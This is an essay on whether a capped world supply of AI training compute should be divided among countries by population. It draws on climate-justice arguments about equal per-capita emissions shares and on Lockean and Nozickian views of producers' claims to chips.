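# Equal per-capita national shares of a capped world supply of AI training compute

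## What the scheme is and where the idea comes from

Equal per-capita division gives each country a share of a limited resource equal to its share of world population. People have long proposed it for greenhouse gas emissions, arguing that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere. The same rule could apply to training compute, the computing operations used to train an AI model, if governments ever agreed to cap the world's total use. A country with a tenth of the world's people would then have permission to use a tenth of the capped amount, regardless of how many AI chips it owned.

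### Counting compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that a training process repeatedly adjusts until the network's output fits its training data. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate that training the most advanced language models takes close to 10²⁷ FLOP.

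Hardware is measured by its speed rather than by a total number of operations, so it needs a different unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI, sets that capacity at 990 trillion operations per second in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. At that speed, one H100 performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, and a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 of them almost four months. In practice it would take longer, because chips do not hold their rated speed through a whole run.

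Traders have begun to use much the same unit. In May 2026, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced futures contracts on computing power that convert time on other chips into hours on one H100. The Chinese company DataCanvas already bills customers in a smaller unit, which can be converted to H100 hours with one multiplication.

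*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulators look to compute rather than the other main inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. A large training run needs thousands of them in one place, drawing a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, and inspectors can check the chips' output because it is expressed as a number. The supply chain is also very narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the memory that goes with them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines.

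Actual counts of compute are so far less complete than the theory suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A regulator could therefore count compute well enough to cap it, but only with declarations and inspections that no international body now has the power to demand.

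### Thresholds and totals

Most proposals to limit training compute set a per-run threshold, which is a maximum size for any single training run. Only an aggregate cap, which limits the world total, creates a finite supply to share. Under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, every company could lawfully carry out a thousand runs just below the threshold, because one company's runs don't reduce another's allowance.

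*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023, revised September 2025) uses the word "cap" for a threshold, which can mislead. The draft treaty bans AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and requires states to regulate those above 10²¹. One article commits the parties to work in good faith towards spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world, but it sets no quantities or shares.

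MIRI's 2025 draft has the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower one of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. The two texts count operations in different number formats, so 10²⁴ is not quite the same amount of work in both. Developers would have to report any run above 10²², and states would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. A cluster of 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement begins as a bargain between the United States and China, and other countries join later. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example of a far looser limit on the size of training runs, 10²⁷ FLOP.

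There are partial exceptions. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements and found caps on chip production in two of them, including MIRI's. A production cap does limit a total, because it slows the growth of the world's stock of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers limits per actor, such as a maximum of five H100s each or a budget of operations that renews at regular intervals. Limits per actor don't cap the world total unless somebody also fixes the number of actors.

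A per-capita scheme therefore requires choosing a world total, a step the treaty drafts mostly omit. Governments could state the total in FLOP per year, which limits how much computing countries do, or in H100-equivalents, which limits how much chip capacity they own. The second limit is easier to inspect, but it does not single out training, because the same chips also run finished models for users (inference).

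Sastry and colleagues discuss two ways to limit the total supply of AI compute. Regulators could cap the number of AI chips manufacturers produce each year. They note that this would raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute, and give governments no say over who gets the chips beyond pricing some buyers out. Alternatively, a public "compute reserve", perhaps run by several governments, could buy most leading chips at market price, then sell or lease them at a pace it judged safe. Under either approach, the chips are allocated by auction, discretion or formula.

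### The formula

Call a country's population P, the population of the world W, and the cap C. Then:

share = P / W

entitlement = share × C

The entitlement is permission to use a stated amount of compute under the cap. It does not include chips, and a country can have either without the other.

In an invented world of three countries and a billion people, the countries now use 10 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year for training, nearly all of it in rich Arden. They agree to cap the total at half that amount. The table gives each country's yearly amount in units of 10²⁷ FLOP.

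| Country | Population | Present use | Equal per capita | Grandfathering | Equal per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 100 million | 8.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.67 |
| Brask | 300 million | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Corvia | 600 million | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| World | 1 billion | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Grandfathering divides a cap in proportion to what each party already uses or holds. Bornstein and Bedi write it as past use multiplied by a factor between zero and one. Here the factor is one half, so every country gives up half of what it had. Equal shares per state have a precedent in arms control. In the 1991 START treaty, which MIRI's annotations cite, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a ceiling of 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. In climate research, *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) uses several competing rules,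 including grandfathering, equal per-capita allocation and ability to pay.

Arden does worst under per-capita shares, losing 94% of its present use. Brask happens to keep the amount it uses now, and Corvia gets six times its present use. Each person's entitlement is the same in every country, 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, or about 84 minutes on one H100. Equal shares per state would give Arden six times as much compute per citizen as Corvia, and grandfathering would give it 96 times as much.

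The shares do not depend on the size of the cap, which is convenient because the cap would probably change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects any limit on training to rise in stages as signatories satisfy themselves that the risks have fallen. His limit applies to the training of a single AI, but a cap on the world total could rise the same way. If Arden and its neighbours doubled their cap, every entitlement would double without anyone renegotiating the proportions.

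An aggregate cap does not replace a threshold, though. The formula would let Corvia use its whole entitlement on one run three times the size of today's largest. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous models would need both kinds of limit.

Applying the formula also requires choosing a baseline year, whose population figures fix the shares, and an attribution rule, which assigns compute to a country by where it is located, who owns it or who uses it. If a company from Arden owns a data centre in Brask and rents it to a laboratory in Corvia, the laboratory's training run could plausibly count against the entitlement of any of the three countries.

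Arden would also have to sign. Measured in compute alone, its disagreement payoff, the bargaining theorists' term for what a party gets without an agreement, is 8.0, sixteen times its per-capita entitlement. That figure leaves out whatever danger the cap was supposed to reduce. The rule's main advantage in a negotiation may be that it is obvious. It could serve as a focal point, an outcome that bargainers settle on because each expects the others to expect it.

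### Who has discussed dividing compute

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to divide a world total of training compute among countries by population, but related ideas each contain some parts of the scheme.

Sastry and colleagues treat the distribution of compute between countries as a policy aim in its own right. Governments can make compute harder for particular countries to obtain, as American export controls do, or they can make sure that particular countries have some. To help the Global South soon, Sastry and colleagues suggest setting aside a fraction of existing capacity at subsidised prices, but they don't specify the fraction or a formula for dividing it. They also doubt that reserving chips for delivery to poorer countries would do much good for now, because many lack the electricity, water supply and specialist knowledge that a large data centre needs. Later sections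 use the term "conversion capacity" to mean how much benefit a country gets from a unit of compute, given its power supply, skills, data and institutions.

Bornstein and Bedi come closer to an actual allotment, but theirs goes to companies. Each year a governing body would give every large AI company free allowances for the computing it does to serve users. They exclude training because they fear that a general cap on development would be unrealistic and would damage research. They also reject equal allowances, because a company with hundreds of millions of users should not get the same number as a startup. The formula would instead multiply a company's output by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor. It puts no limit on output, so total allowances can grow with demand, and the scheme has no aggregate cap even though it is called cap-and-trade.

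Their mathematics is more useful for national shares than their allotment rule. In the model, a company gains from each extra FLOP, though less and less; it pays a running cost of *a* per FLOP; and it can buy or sell permission at a price of *b*. With *k* standing for how strongly performance responds to computing, the company does best by using

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

and the size of its allowance appears nowhere in the expression. The allowance settles only how much permission the company has left to sell or must go out and buy.

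The same reasoning applies to countries in place of companies. Suppose Arden will pay whatever it takes to use 4.0 units, the amount it would have under grandfathering. It starts with 0.5 and buys 3.5 from its neighbours, who keep 1.0 between them, as they would have under grandfathering. The distribution of compute is nearly the same under both rules, but under the per-capita rule Arden has paid its neighbours for most of its share. The payment is scarcity rent, which is what an entitlement is worth because the cap makes compute scarce, over and above the cost of hardware and power. With free trade, then, a per-capita rule might redistribute money more than it redistributes AI development. The model assumes a fixed price and traders who care only about performance and cost. A government that wanted compute for its armed forces, or wanted to keep it from a rival, might refuse to sell at any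 price.

Other proposals distribute revenue from permits rather than shares of compute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) summarises a scenario by Larsen and colleagues, called "Plan A", in which countries cap their total production of compute and robots. Companies bid for tradable permits, and the state pays the proceeds to its citizens as a universal dividend. Plan A therefore treats citizens equally, but only as recipients of cash. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) would use some of the revenue from permit auctions to fund AI infrastructure and auditing in emerging economies.

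In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen propose that companies slow the growth of AI capabilities by moving chips within each company to other work. In their illustration, pacing cuts the share of a company's compute spent on research that makes models more capable from 66% to 20%, with 51% going to customer service workloads. Companies would log every workload, sort the log into capabilities work and the rest, and publish the proportions, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The proposal doesn't allocate compute among countries, but a national cap on training, as opposed to chips, would need similar bookkeeping. Dean and Larsen admit that workloads are hard to classify, because a conversation with a customer becomes training material if the company later trains on it. They estimate that with extra safeguards auditors could keep the error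 to about 6%, even against companies that try to cheat, though nobody has yet run such a system.

One government has written national compute quantities into a regulation. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped exports of advanced chips to most countries at the equivalent of nearly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, regardless of size, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. The rule hardly divided a common total, since one exporter set the numbers, eighteen destinations had no ceiling, and approved cloud companies could ship outside the limits. The United States never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

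### The debate after September 2026

Politicians and executives are arguing about whether to slow AI down, but have hardly begun to discuss who would get what under a limit. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its development through outside evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries and, eventually, global coordination. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that he did not propose halting training and that he wants democracies to stay ahead of China. President Trump rejected a slowdown, while President Xi Jinping offered developing economies a China-led network for open-source AI, as Hsiao (2026) recounts in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call, while Mark Zuckerberg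 of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted it, according to The Brussels Times' opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. The article argues that the two presidents' meeting later that month proved that neither intends to slow down and that other countries are excluded from the discussion. In November the United States began requiring data centres abroad to have chips under an American licence if they give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its compute through such remote access, but doubts that Washington will enforce the rule.

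## The argument for equal shares of the atmosphere

The atmosphere can take only so much greenhouse gas before warming becomes dangerous, so climate negotiators have a limited amount of emissions to divide. *Just Emissions* (Caney 2012) cites an estimate by Myles Allen, David Frame and colleagues that the world has an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C if people emit less than a trillion tonnes of carbon between 1750 and 2500. People had already emitted about half of that, leaving a little under 500 billion tonnes.

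Dividing the total equally among the seven billion people alive in 2012 would have given each of them about 70 tonnes of carbon. The average American emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2006 (Sinden 2010, *Shifting the Domestic and International Logjams on Climate Change*), which is about 5.5 tonnes of carbon. At that rate, an American would use up an equal share in about 13 years. The average Chinese person would take almost 60 years, and the average Indian about two centuries. Real shares would be smaller because some of the total would have to go to people born later, but the relative gaps between countries would be the same.

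### Who gets credit for oceans and forests

One early argument for equal shares concerned how to credit countries for natural sinks, the processes in oceans, forests and soils that remove greenhouse gases from the air. In the 1990–91 edition of *World Resources*, the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research group in Washington, concluded that developing countries contributed nearly half of global warming. Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* explains that the WRI gave each country credit for the sinks in proportion to its emissions, so countries that polluted more received more credit. Agarwal and Narain (1991), writing for the Centre for Science and Environment in India, objected to this method in *Global warming in an unequal world* and called the WRI's conclusion environmental colonialism.

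If E is what a country emits, A is what the world's sinks absorb, and c is the fraction of the credit that goes to that country, then:

net contribution = E − (c × A)

The WRI used the country's share of world emissions for c, while Agarwal and Narain used the country's share of world population. The invented world of Arden, Brask and Corvia shows that this choice matters a great deal. Suppose the three countries together emit 10 billion tonnes a year and the sinks absorb 5 billion.

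| Country | Share of population | Emissions | Net, with credit by emissions | Net, with credit by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 10% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Brask | 30% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Corvia | 60% | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| World | 100% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

All three countries add to the problem if credit is allocated according to emissions, but if it is allocated according to population, Arden causes the whole problem and Corvia has credit left over. Agarwal and Narain reached a similar conclusion about real countries. In an excerpt published by ThePrint, they argue that India and China are not responsible for any of the carbon dioxide or methane building up in the air. They then proposed a worldwide system of tradeable permits.

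A critic in India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* saw some justice in Agarwal and Narain's politics but accused them of manipulating data themselves. The critic objected that population has nothing to do with natural sinks, and that countries with growing populations would win growing quotas. Using each country's population in a fixed baseline year would prevent the quotas from growing this way. But a country's emissions give it no obvious claim to the sinks either, and the WRI's method amounts to grandfathering. Scientists can measure how much gas the oceans absorb, but they can't determine from that which country deserves the credit, so Agarwal and Narain needed a moral argument.

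### The premises

Their own statement of it is short. In a passage that Sinden quotes, they write that "this vital global common should be shared equally on a per capita basis". She lists the philosopher Peter Singer's *One World* (2002) among many other works that reach the same conclusion. Another is by the campaigner Aubrey Meyer, who wrote in 2000 that the atmosphere "belongs equally to everyone if it belongs to anyone at all". Set out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

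1. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases is limited, so one person's emissions leave less room for everyone else's.
2. Nobody made that capacity.
3. Nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else.
4. When people have equally good claims to something they can divide, each of them should get an equal share.
5. So each person should get an equal share of the emissions that the world can safely allow.

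Few people dispute that there is a limit, though its size depends on how much warming, and how much risk of it, the world is willing to accept. Because nobody made the atmosphere, no country can claim it the way a farmer claims a crop. But a country might still claim a larger share because it was using the atmosphere first, its winters are colder, or its forests do much of the absorbing. The premise that nobody has a better claim holds only if all of these arguments fail, so it needs far more defence than the other two premises.

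Many writers leave out the step from equal claims to equal shares because it seems too obvious to state, but Sinden writes that when a group divides up a resource its members used to hold in common, the default is equal shares. Her precedents are the Law of the Sea Convention, which requires states to divide revenue from seabed minerals equitably, and Alaska, which pays every eligible resident the same dividend from its oil fund. Alaska is the better example, since "equitably" need not mean "equally". But unlike Alaskans, the world's population doesn't live under one government that collects the money and pays it out.

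Supporters of equal shares also disagree with one another. Caney notes that some give the basic right to individuals and others to states, and that they disagree about whether past emissions should count. Some would give countries with high past emissions less from now on. Others would ignore past emissions, including Singer, because he thinks this should make it easier for countries to agree. In every version, governments would probably receive the permits, because billions of individuals can't easily trade with one another. A separate problem is whether governments would pass the benefit on to their citizens.

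### From common ownership to equal shares

Margalioth and Rudich (2013), in *Close Examination of the Principle of Global Per-Capita Allocation*, think the argument has no moral weight, despite its intuitive appeal. They find no support for its assumptions that people own the earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases and that they own it equally. If the atmosphere belongs to nobody, the most likely rule is first come, first served, which would justify today's unequal use. If it belongs to everybody, equal portions still need a justification. Margalioth and Rudich quote the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that an equal distribution is as arbitrary as any other unless there is some independent reason for equality.

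Ordinary joint ownership supports their view. Neighbours who own a garden together rarely divide it into equal plots. They might open the whole garden to everyone, vote on what to plant, or rent it out and spend the rent on roof repairs. Each owner has a say in how the garden is used, but not necessarily a portion to use or sell.

Supporters can answer the first-come, first-served argument by pointing out that early use takes nothing from others only while the resource is plentiful. Once it is scarce, every extra tonne a heavy user emits means either more warming or less room for others to emit, and having emitted first is a poor justification to offer someone born later in a poorer country.

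Advocates of equal shares have more trouble showing that the portions should be equal. They usually put the burden of proof on whoever wants more. Sinden cites the political scientist Cecilia Albin, who traces this idea to the natural-law view that people share the same human characteristics, so anyone who wants to treat them differently must give a special reason. The argument works well against a country that simply wants to keep what it has, but less well against one that can point to a relevant difference. Margalioth and Rudich observe that people are alike in some ways and different in others, and that a principle of equality doesn't determine which differences matter. Someone who needs more fuel to keep warm in winter, for example, may have a special reason. Equal division therefore makes sense as a starting point, but a good enough claim to more would override it.

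Margalioth and Rudich also accuse supporters of equal shares of inconsistency about forests. Forests absorb carbon dioxide, and large forests, like the atmosphere, are mostly gifts of nature. Yet developing countries don't propose to divide the absorbing capacity of the world's forests equally too. Margalioth and Rudich infer that these countries don't really believe in equal division. That seems too quick, because a government might leave its forests out just to avoid a quarrel over sovereignty. The inconsistency is also fairly easy to fix. By Margalioth and Rudich's own account, states could share the absorbing capacity of their forests and keep every other right over them. Countries with a lot of forest might then find equal shares less attractive.

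### Emissions and everything else people have

Caney's objection is more surprising because he is an egalitarian who thinks justice requires a kind of global equality. He argues that egalitarians care about the total package of goods each person has, which gives them no reason to equalise each item in it. He cites Derek Bell and David Miller for fuller versions of this point.

Dividing emission permits equally can make people's total holdings less equal. Suppose justice requires Ana and Ben to have goods worth 100 each, and they do. Ana has permits worth 10 and other goods worth 90, while Ben has permits worth 30 and other goods worth 70. If a reformer then divides the permits equally, each of them gets permits worth 20, which leaves Ana with 110 in total and Ben with 90.

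Caney adds that people need a minimum of some goods whatever else they own, because no amount of money makes up for having too little food or sleep. He also says the mix of goods should reflect people's own choices where possible. Neither qualification requires equal emissions.

The philosopher Steve Vanderheiden argues that states may own the resources on their territory, but that the atmosphere lies outside every country's borders and is a common global resource, which people should share equally. Caney answers that other resources also fit this description, namely minerals under the deep seabed, fish stocks, the Arctic and Antarctic, the orbits that weather and television satellites use, the radio spectrum, and the capacity of the oceans to absorb waste. If people are entitled to equal shares of what they own in common, each should get an equal share of the total value of all these resources,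 so someone with a smaller share of emissions could have a larger share of the fish.

Defenders can reply that people do treat some goods separately, an idea the economist James Tobin called specific egalitarianism. Nobody thinks a rich citizen should have fewer votes to make up for having more money. Caney considers several of Tobin's examples and concludes that the reasons for equality in those cases do not apply to emissions. Equal votes express people's equal standing as citizens, but Caney sees no such meaning in the ability to emit carbon dioxide, which he considers more like the ability to afford a holiday.

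Tobin also discusses food stamps, which governments give out instead of cash because they don't trust everyone to buy enough food. There is a similar worry about trustees, such as parents who might spend a child's allowance on themselves. Both are reasons to provide a particular good instead of money. But Caney argues that the good here would be energy, which a government can supply with solar panels or a dam without giving anyone a right to emit. He also regards the worry about trustees as a matter of policy design, not of what people are owed.

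A practical defence of treating emissions separately is that countries also disagree about trade, poverty and development, and may settle nothing if they try to settle everything at once. Caney replies that people who can't agree on what a perfectly just world looks like may still agree on a minimum, such as meeting everyone's basic needs, and can divide emissions with that minimum in mind. He also doubts that treating emissions separately would help. Brazil, South Africa, India and China insisted that any fair division must take their development needs into account, and China alone produced 24% of the world's carbon dioxide. He notes that, on Richard Benedick's account, the treaties to protect the ozone layer succeeded only because negotiators tied the limits on ozone-destroying chemicals to money, technology and the threat of trade restrictions.

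Linking issues in negotiations has a mixed record, though. It helped in one case, but the 2009 climate talks in Copenhagen, which covered money as well as emissions, ended with only a non-binding three-page political agreement, as Sinden recounts.

Some defenders of equal shares say that climate negotiators have power only over emissions. Caney points out that they also hand out money, and that rich countries had pledged $100 billion a year. Even negotiators who controlled only permits could give extra ones to the poorest countries, which could sell them and spend the proceeds on clinics or schools.

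Trade in permits raises a deeper problem, which John Broome and Andrew Williams each suggested to Caney. If countries can freely buy and sell every permit, whoever distributes permits is in effect distributing money. It would be odd to distribute that money by one principle and all other money by another. Caney agrees, but notes that the argument depends on making every permit tradeable, which many people oppose.

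All of this counts against equal shares as a basic principle of justice, but much less against them as a rule that governments might adopt because it is simple and they can't agree on anything better. Caney draws the same distinction when he says practical worries can show only that acting on the correct principle might be counterproductive.

### Energy, food and a decent life

A simpler argument for equal shares starts from need. Everyone should have a decent standard of living, and everyone needs the same amount of emissions to reach it, so everyone should get the same permits. Even if those premises were true, the world might have emissions left over after meeting everyone's needs, and the argument doesn't require dividing the surplus equally. Caney concedes that there might be no surplus if the standard is high, clean energy is scarce and the safe limit is low. But he denies that everyone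 needs the same amount, because people in cold places need more heating, some people depend on electrical medical equipment, and some disabled people need more transport.

People also want emissions only for what they make possible, such as warm homes, cooked food and a way to get to work. The philosopher Tim Hayward makes this point about human rights in a passage that Caney quotes. He argues that subsistence is what matters, and that a right to emit is at best one means to it.

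In Caney's example, A may emit one tonne of greenhouse gas a year and B only 0.75, which is unfair to B under equal shares. But suppose the government makes B's house and appliances a third more efficient. B can now do as much with 0.75 tonnes as A can with a full tonne (0.75 × 4/3 = 1), and it is hard to see what complaint B still has. Clean power has the same effect, and so does using fertiliser more efficiently or changing what cattle eat, which lets farmers produce as much food with lower emissions.

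Caney calls this narrow substitutability. One good is a narrow substitute for another if it brings the same specific benefit, as when a bus is as cheap, comfortable and frequent as the train. Wide substitutability, which is looser, means that a person with less of one good is no worse off overall because they have more of something quite different, like Ana with her other goods.

Caney accepts that clean energy often isn't a perfect substitute for fossil fuels, since wind is intermittent, dams displace people, and some alternatives cost more. He says a few alternatives are too harmful to use, some are as good as fossil fuels, some are better, such as a car whose fuel savings exceed its extra purchase price, and some become as good once the user is compensated. His objection therefore depends partly on technology. Where clean energy is plentiful, an unequal division of permits does little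 harm, but until somebody supplies an alternative, permits may matter very much to a poor country that has only coal.

Vanderheiden tries to address this concern without abandoning equal shares. He would first cover the emissions that people need for subsistence, then divide the rest equally. This avoids wrongly assuming that everyone has the same needs, but someone has to decide which emissions count as subsistence, and the rule is no longer a simple head count.

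Caney would start from what justice entitles people to, rather than from population. He would check that the planet can sustain it, then work out the emissions it requires, allowing for other sources of energy. A clinic needs refrigeration for vaccines and light for operations, so planners would estimate the electricity and then ask whether it has to come from fossil fuels. This fits the moral point better than equal permits do. The per-capita rule gives every country a number straight away, however, while Caney acknowledges that his approach gives no definite answer. Planners can meet the same needs with many combinations of energy, and governments would have to negotiate which to use.

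### Poverty and the chance of a treaty

Equal shares would move a lot of money from rich countries to poor ones, and some people support them for that reason. However, the rule is a rather imprecise way to help the poor, since some rich countries have large populations and some poor ones have small populations. A country's gain depends on how its emissions per person compare with the world average. A rich country that runs on hydropower could have permits to sell, while a poor one that is clearing its forests might have to buy them. Margalioth and Rudich say that anyone who wants to help poor countries should look directly at their income.

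They support this with figures from the legal scholar David Weisbach, who counted emissions from changes in land use, such as deforestation, as well as from burning fuel. High-income countries among the top twenty emitters were responsible for 36% of cumulative emissions, and the other countries in the top twenty for 41%. The figures show that high emitters are not all rich, but they don't show who would lose under equal shares, because they are totals for whole countries. A populous country can be among the largest emitters and still emit less per person than average.

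The other worry is that rich countries would never sign. Margalioth and Rudich quote the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who estimate that equal shares would transfer hundreds of billions of dollars from the United States to other nations. Margalioth and Rudich think asking for such sums would make the talks fail. They suggest that negotiators concentrate on a carbon tax at the same rate everywhere, which would cut emissions without anyone having to divide a total among countries.

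This objection is about politics, and a country's refusal to pay doesn't show that it owes nothing. Margalioth and Rudich themselves expect countries to stay out of a treaty they think unfair, or to cheat on it, so a treaty that ignored developing countries' sense of justice could also fail.

Supporters have suggested ways to soften the blow. Meyer would let heavy emitters keep more than equal shares at first and move to equality over time. In a simple version, if g is a country's share of present emissions and p its share of population, then after t years of a transition that lasts T years:

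share = (1 − t/T) × g + (t/T) × p

Arden, with 80% of emissions and 10% of the people, would have 45% of the permits at the halfway point. The formula gives Arden time to adjust but makes Corvia wait for its full share.

Sinden would start with American voters. Under her "cap-and-dividend" plan, the United States government would auction all its domestic permits and send every resident an equal cheque. She hopes that people who came to think of the cheque as their share of the atmosphere might see why developing countries count emissions per person. She presents this as a possibility and offers no evidence that it would happen.

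### Property, harm and ability to pay

Equal shares track poverty badly, and how much that matters depends on why rich countries should pay. Sinden separates the question of who should pay from the question of where to cut emissions. It is most efficient to start where cuts are cheapest, which is often in developing countries, but it doesn't follow that those countries should bear the cost. She treats the question of who pays as a problem of dividing up a resource. People also argue about it on the basis of wrongful harm or ability to pay, but only the resource view leads to equal shares.

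On the resource view, the atmosphere is a kind of common property, and anyone who uses more than an equal share must buy the excess from people who use less. The wealth of the buyer and seller doesn't matter, just as a landlord can collect rent from a poorer tenant. Someone can therefore defend equal shares on this ground while admitting that they match need poorly.

If rich countries should pay because they have done wrongful harm, they should pay in proportion to the damage they caused. Developed countries have 20% of the world's people but, by Sinden's figures, emitted 80% of the accumulated greenhouse gases, so they would pay about 80% of the cost. Population doesn't enter into that calculation. It could still matter, because Margalioth and Rudich note that a country can be guilty of taking more than its fair share only if there is some benchmark for a fair share. If that benchmark is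 equality per person, the argument from harm depends on part of the argument about property.

If rich countries should pay because they can afford to, the amount each country pays should depend on its income, not on its population or past emissions.

These views are easy to confuse because rich countries would pay most of the bill under all of them. But they give different results for a small, rich country that has always run on hydropower and emitted very little. It would pay a good deal if countries paid according to their means, and almost nothing if they paid for the harm they had caused. Under equal shares it would receive money, because it could sell its spare permits.

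The argument for equal shares therefore depends on the premise that nobody has a better claim than anyone else to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions. Scarcity explains why people need a rule for dividing that capacity, and since nobody made the atmosphere, nobody can claim to own it as its maker, but neither point shows that the shares should be equal.

### When the argument works

The same reasoning could apply to another good, but someone would have to show that the good meets the following conditions. The atmosphere clearly meets those about scarcity and origin, and the objections above concern the rest. The list omits whether the losing countries would sign a treaty, because that affects the chance of an agreement, not whether the claim to equal shares is sound.

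1. There is a limited total, and one person's use leaves less for others.
2. Nobody made the good, or those who made it have no special claim to it.
3. Nobody has a better claim on other grounds, such as earlier use, greater need, or control of the territory where the good is found.
4. Everyone has a claim to the good in the first place, and it is a claim to a separate portion. A claim to a vote on how to use the good would lead to a different rule.
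5. There is a reason to divide this good by itself instead of counting it together with everything else people have. A practical reason is enough if equal shares are only meant to be a workable treaty rule.
6. People can't easily get the same benefits in another way, and equal amounts of the good do roughly the same for each of them.

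## Whether individuals have a claim to compute

The argument for equal shares of the atmosphere relies on the fact that nobody made the atmosphere. It can't apply to AI chips as it stands, because somebody designed, made and paid for every one of them.

Compute is scarce at any given moment, because two laboratories can't use the same chip at once. But factories make more chips every year, and a laboratory that wants more compute can usually pay for it, so there is a fixed total to divide only if governments impose one. Trained models aren't scarce in this sense. Sastry and colleagues call them non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's.

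### The producer's claim

The best-known argument that makers own what they make is in Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke begins much as supporters of equal shares do, with an earth that God gave to everyone in common. He then asks how anyone could come to own part of it without first getting everyone's agreement.

Locke argues that people own their bodies, and so their labour. When someone takes a thing out of its natural state by working on it, they join their labour to it and it becomes theirs, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A man who gathers acorns under an oak owns them as soon as he picks them up, since it would be odd to say that he came to own them only when he boiled or ate them. Locke adds that the man would have starved if he had needed the consent of all mankind.

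Locke held that labour creates property, and he counted turf cut by his servant as his own. The example matters for chips because nobody makes one alone. Nvidia's engineers design the chip for a salary, TSMC's workers manufacture it for theirs, and a data-centre company buys it with its investors' money. If everyone involved agreed to these exchanges, the final owner's title goes back to the people who did the work.

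The American philosopher Robert Nozick based his theory of justice on titles of this kind. According to *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026), he rejected the term "distributive justice" because it suggests that goods can be shared out without regard to how people produced them. In his view, giving Corvia three-fifths of the world's chips because it has three-fifths of the people would treat the chips as if no one had produced them.

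Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, doubts that people come to own a thing by mixing their labour with it. He asks whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. If people instead own what they work on because they make it more valuable, it is unclear why they should own the whole thing and not only the value they added. He says nobody has worked out a coherent scheme for owning added value.

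Nozick puts more weight on Locke's condition that enough be left for others. Taking something out of common use can make other people worse off because they can no longer claim it for themselves or because they can no longer use it as freely as before. Nozick counts only the second loss, and he allows the owner to compensate for it.

Two of Nozick's examples show how well this version protects chip makers. In the first, the owner of the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, even if the others dried up through no fault of his. In the second, a medical researcher makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. He does nothing wrong, because sick people are no worse off than if he had never made the drug, and anyone can still use the chemicals. Nvidia looks much more like the researcher, since H100s wouldn't exist without it.

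A company that bought nearly all the world's chips would be a harder case. Nozick says that a person may not buy all the drinkable water, just as he may not claim it all. But the buyer does wrong only if other people end up worse off than they would be in a world where nobody could own such things. Nozick admits that this baseline is very low, and expects an owner to leave people below it only in something like a catastrophe.

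Nozick writes that things come into the world already attached to people who have entitlements over them. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, calls this "relevantly false" and asks why it wasn't theft when people first turned common resources into private property. Makers also use materials and knowledge they didn't create, so they may not have a claim to the product's full value. Nozick himself would limit how long patents last, because someone else would probably have made the same invention eventually.

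These criticisms may justify taxing chip owners, perhaps heavily. They don't give each person in the world an equal claim to the chips, because that would require completely ignoring who made them. The premise that nobody made the good is false for hardware, even if the criticisms are correct.

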